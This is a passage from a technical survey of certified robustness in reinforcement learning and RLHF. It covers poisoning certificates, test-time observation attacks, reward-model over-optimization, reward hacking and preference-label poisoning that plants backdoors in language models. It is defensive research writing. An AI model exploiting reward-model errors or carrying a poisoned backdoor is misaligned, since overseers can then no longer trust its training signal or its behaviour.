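In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues report that the certified return on Freeway stays above half its clean value with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. These percentages must refer to datasets of different sizes, because 0.008% of Liu and colleagues' 976 Freeway trajectories would be less than one trajectory. In the dataset that Wu and colleagues used for COPA, 0.008% is about 10 trajectories, while 7.17% of 976 is 70. So although the percentages differ by a factor of about 900, the number of poisoned trajectories tolerated is only about seven times as large. Even this comparison is loose, since COPA's lower bound is for the return in one fixed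 short episode, while the later bound is for the average return over full-length episodes. Wu and colleagues also count a replaced trajectory as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one.

### What the certificates cost

Both methods lower performance on clean data. On Freeway, deep Q-learning without noise scored 20.1, compared with about 16.5 for either defence. On Breakout, raising the noise to $\sigma=2$ cut the return from 389 to 103 for C51, an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns.

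Both also train many policies, 50 in these experiments. Wu and colleagues trained each subpolicy on as many samples as the ordinary policy, so training took about 50 times as much computation. Running the policy is also slower. A Freeway episode took 79 seconds with 50 subpolicies and a variable window, compared with 2.5 seconds for one policy.

COPA's guarantees are deterministic, whereas those from noisy training hold only with a stated probability, because the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ are estimated from 50 training runs. With three actions and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote shows only that $p_1$ is at least 0.85. The lower bound on the return applies to an average over possible training runs, so a single run can produce a policy whose return is below that bound.

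Neither method checks whether a stable action is a good one. For example, a driving policy trained on data from reckless drivers may be certified to keep speeding even if that data is poisoned. A certified return is more informative in this case, if the rewards used to measure it are correct.

Sometimes an engineer only needs to rule out certain actions. In the car example, nine changes can stop the car from braking, but even twelve cannot make it accelerate. Ghitu and Wicker call this weaker property validity and certify it separately from stability.

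### Altered observations at test time

A certificate against poisoning says nothing about an attacker who leaves the training data alone and later falsifies what the agent observes. *CROP* addresses that attack by adding Gaussian noise to the observation many times and averaging the resulting Q-values. If the averages for the best two actions are $q_1$ and $q_2$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action stays the same for any change to the observation of length up to

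$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For averages of 0.7 and 0.4 and $\sigma=0.1$, this length is 0.039. It measures a change in sensor readings or pixels and cannot be converted into a number of poisoned trajectories. Later work has improved the policies that such methods certify. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train policies specifically to have a larger certified radius and report up to twice the certified return of earlier training methods. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify an objective that also penalizes variable returns. They found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raises its certified floor, but that too much caution lowers it again.

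### Newer poisoning certificates

Ghitu and Wicker extend voting certificates to language models, which generate text one token at a time. They divided a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and trained a model on each. For the smallest model, OLMo-1B, altering nine records could not change the first token in 46% of answers. In 55% of cases, altering nine records could not make the answer begin with the first token of a specified unsafe answer.

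Stability disappears quickly as the text gets longer, because one changed token affects all later ones. The opening certified to stay unchanged averaged 6.1 tokens with one altered record and 0.5 with nine. Excluding a particular unsafe answer is easier. The certificates ruled out its continuation for an average of 20.8 tokens with one altered record and 9.2 with nine, at a slightly lower sampling temperature.

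In a separate test, the researchers altered 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. For one target, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. Voting may therefore offer useful protection even without a guarantee.

They also trained models to choose software tools, using supervised examples instead of preferences. With the data split into 500 parts of 100 examples each, the median choice could withstand 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

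Most voting certificates assume that one altered record can completely control a subpolicy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses knowledge of how each model learns, which considerably strengthens the certificates when the data is split into few parts. It covers classifiers with falsified labels, not reinforcement learning. A similar approach might help against reward poisoning, where the attacker can change the rewards but not the states or actions, a restriction that does not strengthen the certificates from COPA or the noise method.

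All the poisoning certificates above also assume that the attacker alters the dataset before training begins. An attacker who supplies human feedback while a model is learning can watch its progress and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes certified bounds on the damage from such adaptive poisoning and uses them to design more robust learning algorithms.

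## Errors in the reward models used to train language models

Rewards can be badly wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ to

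$$\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $\theta$ its parameters. A score difference of 1 means a 73% preference. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually minus a KL penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

Training a language model against a reward model favors answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose a program samples several equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chosen answer's score is too high by 1.8 on average with 16 samples and by 3.2 with 1,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that with $K$ samples and errors whose tails resemble those of a normal distribution with variance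 $v$, the chosen answer's score is too high by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt.

In max-min planning, an adversary picks the rewards after seeing the policy. With a learned reward model, the error is there before the policy is trained, and training moves the policy to where the error is largest. Gao and coauthors measured this effect in 2023, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As training went on, the ordinary reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. This is known as reward hacking or over-optimization.

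### When an error reverses an update

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at single training updates. Their base algorithm, Dr.GRPO, samples $K$ answers to a prompt and computes each answer's advantage, its score minus the group's average:

$$A_j=r_\theta(x,y_j)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_\theta(x,y_k).$$

The update raises the probability of an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. An error that turns a negative advantage positive therefore reinforces an answer that the update should have suppressed.

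The certified sign-preservation radius $\Delta_j$ is the size of the smallest change in the reward model's parameters that flips the sign of $A_j$. Most reward models compute a list of features $h_j$ for each answer and take a weighted sum $w^\top h_j+b$ in a final layer, the head. If the head's weights change by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. The most damaging $\delta$ points along this difference, so

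$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|_2}.$$

Like the stability radius for rewards, this is a gap divided by the size of the difference that a perturbation can exploit.

The formula is exact only if the features stay fixed. For changes to all the parameters, Ono and colleagues give the approximation $|A_j|/\|\nabla_\theta A_j\|_2$, which treats the advantage as linear in the parameters. This approximate radius is never larger than the head radius, so a change elsewhere in the network may flip the sign well within the head radius. Computing the approximation for every answer took too much memory, so their method, SignCert-PO, uses the head radius. In a test with random noise in all the parameters, the head radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same. It is therefore a useful indicator of robustness to such changes, but it does not guarantee that the sign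 will stay the same.

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst-case value over all heads within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j.$$

The table works through a group of four answers with $\epsilon=0.12$.

| Score | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.100 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
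| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The answer with the highest score has such unusual features that its radius is the smallest, and the update now suppresses it.

Ono and colleagues describe the method as down-weighting unreliable answers, but it also reverses many updates. They set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of the answers in each batch has a radius smaller than $\epsilon$, rather than deriving it from an estimate of the reward model's error. All of those answers get negative weights. The fraction was 40% in their best run with the smallest model. An answer that scores barely above average becomes less likely and one barely below becomes more likely, so the correction jumps where the advantage crosses zero, much like the sudden policy changes in *The Policy Cliff*.

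### Results of the reweighting

The experiments used Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). A gold model labelled the training comparisons and was used to measure how often the final answers beat reference answers. The baselines were Dr.GRPO without reweighting; an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement; BSPO, which discourages answers unlike those in the original data; and AdvPO, which optimizes for the worst reward in a confidence region. The table gives win rates in percent.

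| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
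| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and required almost no extra computation. Its leads with the larger models were small compared with the variation between runs. For Pythia 1B, the methods ranked in the same order when an unrelated model, Gemma-3-27B, was used as the judge.

Much of SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a collapse late in training. At its best point during training, Dr.GRPO reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A developer without a gold model would have trouble finding that point, but would have the same trouble choosing SignCert-PO's settings, because Ono and colleagues used the gold model and the evaluation prompts to choose every method's settings.

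Only part of the gain comes from the geometry of the radius. A simpler variant, which ignores the features and treats answers as less reliable the closer their advantage is to zero, reached 54.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from discounting answers that score close to the average.

More robust signs do not always produce better answers. When Ono and colleagues trained the Pythia 1B reward model on 2.3 million comparisons, enough to overfit it, Dr.GRPO won 64.1% of the time and SignCert-PO won between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on the setting. Yet the reward model ranked answers more accurately during training in every SignCert-PO run. SignCert-PO also needs a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed under both algorithms when the penalty was very weak.

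### Planning for the worst reward model

An ensemble of reward models gives a finite uncertainty set. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining the members' scores from one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1J\sum_{i=1}^J e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is the score from member $i$ of $J$. An adversary shifts weight towards the members with low scores and pays a KL cost with weight $\beta$, as in the equivalence behind KL penalties. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a very small one the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the disagreement penalty in the ensemble baseline above.

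That approximation can be far too pessimistic. Suppose eight members score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.6, lower than any member's score.

Taking the lowest score separately for each answer also makes the uncertainty set rectangular, so the set can include combinations of low scores that no single reward model gives. The linear program for a finite set of reward functions avoids this extra caution.

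A more basic problem is that the members make similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that if each of $J$ members has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean score's error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and no number of members can reduce it below 50%. The shared part of the error cannot be measured from the members' scores, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that taking the lowest score prevents over-optimization if at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. By Afrin and Shihab's argument, agreement or disagreement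 within the ensemble cannot confirm this condition.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead allow the scores of all answers to a prompt to change by a total of at most $\delta$, and compare max-min planning with minimax regret. The worst-case reward of a policy $\pi$ is its expected score minus $\delta$ times its largest answer probability. If two answers score 1 and 0.8 and $\delta=0.4$, the max-min policy chooses each half the time. The minimax-regret policy chooses the better one 75% of the time because it still depends on the ranking. Finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard for general polyhedra of rewards, but here the problem splits into one decision per prompt, each with a closed-form solution.

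In their experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained against one reward model while a separate gold model measured its progress. At its peak, the gold score had improved by 1.43 with minimax regret, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO training, 1.00 with an ensemble that used a disagreement penalty, and 0.79 with max-min planning. A cruder version of minimax regret reached only 1.17, so the result depends on the implementation as well as the objective. Achieving these peak improvements also requires stopping training at the right moment.

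Pessimism works better when the preference data constrain it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model to give the answers it would select low scores relative to reference answers, while still predicting the recorded preferences. The adversary can therefore lower scores most where the data provide little evidence. When the highest-scoring of several summaries was selected, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% with the pessimistic one. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later continues training online.

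"Distributionally robust" training may also refer to uncertainty about the prompts. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train a reward model for the worst mixture of examples within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. Average accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at $\rho=0.2$, a gain within the experiment's noise, and fell to 46.4% at $\rho=1$.

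### Poisoned preference labels

An attacker who can edit the comparisons used to train a reward model can introduce errors into it. The damage depends on whether the false labels are random or chosen. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped randomly selected labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were false for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were false for one with 2 billion. The share of pairs ranked correctly did not fall in proportion.

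The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time and 16.3% of the labels are swapped, the recorded preference is 77%. The difference between the two answers' scores falls from 2.20 to 1.21, but the preferred answer still scores higher, as it does for any swap rate below 50%. Random swaps still leave a bias that training can exploit. With half the labels swapped, the comparisons carried no information, and the reward model favoured longer answers more strongly than before.

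In a related test, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports RewardBench accuracies of 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomized and 75.7% with half.

An attacker who chooses which data to change can change far less of it. According to *SAFER* (2025), some earlier attacks manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, and others poisoned 0.5% of the preference data to plant backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Steering a model's behaviour more broadly may be harder. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which misleading the learner can require adding a large set of poisoned comparisons.

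The effect of a false label is easier to bound than that of a false reward, because an attacker can set a reward to any number but can only reverse a comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta z)$, where $z$ measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$, flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly $\beta\nabla z$. If the policy is log-linear in fixed features, $\nabla z$ is the difference between the two answers' features and stays constant during training.

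*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this property to limit the damage from up to $K$ flipped labels. One version removes the $K$ preference pairs with the greatest potential impact, and another gives such pairs less weight. The bound on the damage includes the bias from discarding good data, but it applies to the gradient, not to the quality of the answers. The method also requires choosing $K$ in advance, as with other defences for fixed datasets.

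SignCert-PO does not require access to the preference data, but it cannot detect attacks that poison that data. A reward model that has firmly learned a poisoned preference can give the wrong answer a large advantage and a large radius.

### What carries over from finite MDPs

The assumption that transitions are known fits language models unusually well, because adding a token to a text has a known result. A policy's expected reward is therefore linear in the reward function. Uncertain transitions are a difficulty only when the model acts on the outside world as well as writing text.

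An exact stability radius requires comparing the best action with every alternative in every state, but Ono and colleagues compare only eight sampled answers per prompt. Robust planning also assumes that the planner can choose any policy. This assumption fails for a language model, which uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update for one prompt therefore changes the answers to others, and even an answer whose advantage has the correct sign may become less likely.

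Wang and colleagues' closed-form solution treats all possible texts as a finite list. As $\delta$ grows, the solution approaches a uniform choice among these texts, almost all of which are gibberish. Their algorithm avoids this by rescaling the probabilities within a small group of sampled answers, so the algorithm no longer solves the problem the theory describes.

The uncertainty sets are also hard to match to real errors. A uniform bound $e$ on the score error implies that the reward model correctly ranks every pair whose scores differ by more than $2e$. During Dr.GRPO training on Pythia 1B, the reward model agreed with the gold model on an average of 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A bound large enough to cover such errors would give only a very weak guarantee. Wang and colleagues let $\delta$ grow as the policy moves away from the original model, but they set its initial value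 by comparing the reward model with a gold model.

An uncertainty set defined as a ball around the weights of the reward model's head can exclude the true reward, because no head can give different scores to two answers with the same features, even if people prefer one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes errors that are easier to observe, in which rewording an answer without changing its meaning reverses the reward model's preference. If two versions deserve the same reward but their scores differ by $g$, at least one score is off by at least $g/2$. Such tests can show that an uncertainty set is too small, but not that it is large enough.

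Measuring the errors that all members of an ensemble share requires outside evidence. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own errors cannot be distinguished from the shared ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that two judges can distinguish them if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. They recommend combining different kinds of checks, such as an exact verifier and a separate model, but many writing tasks have no exact verifier.
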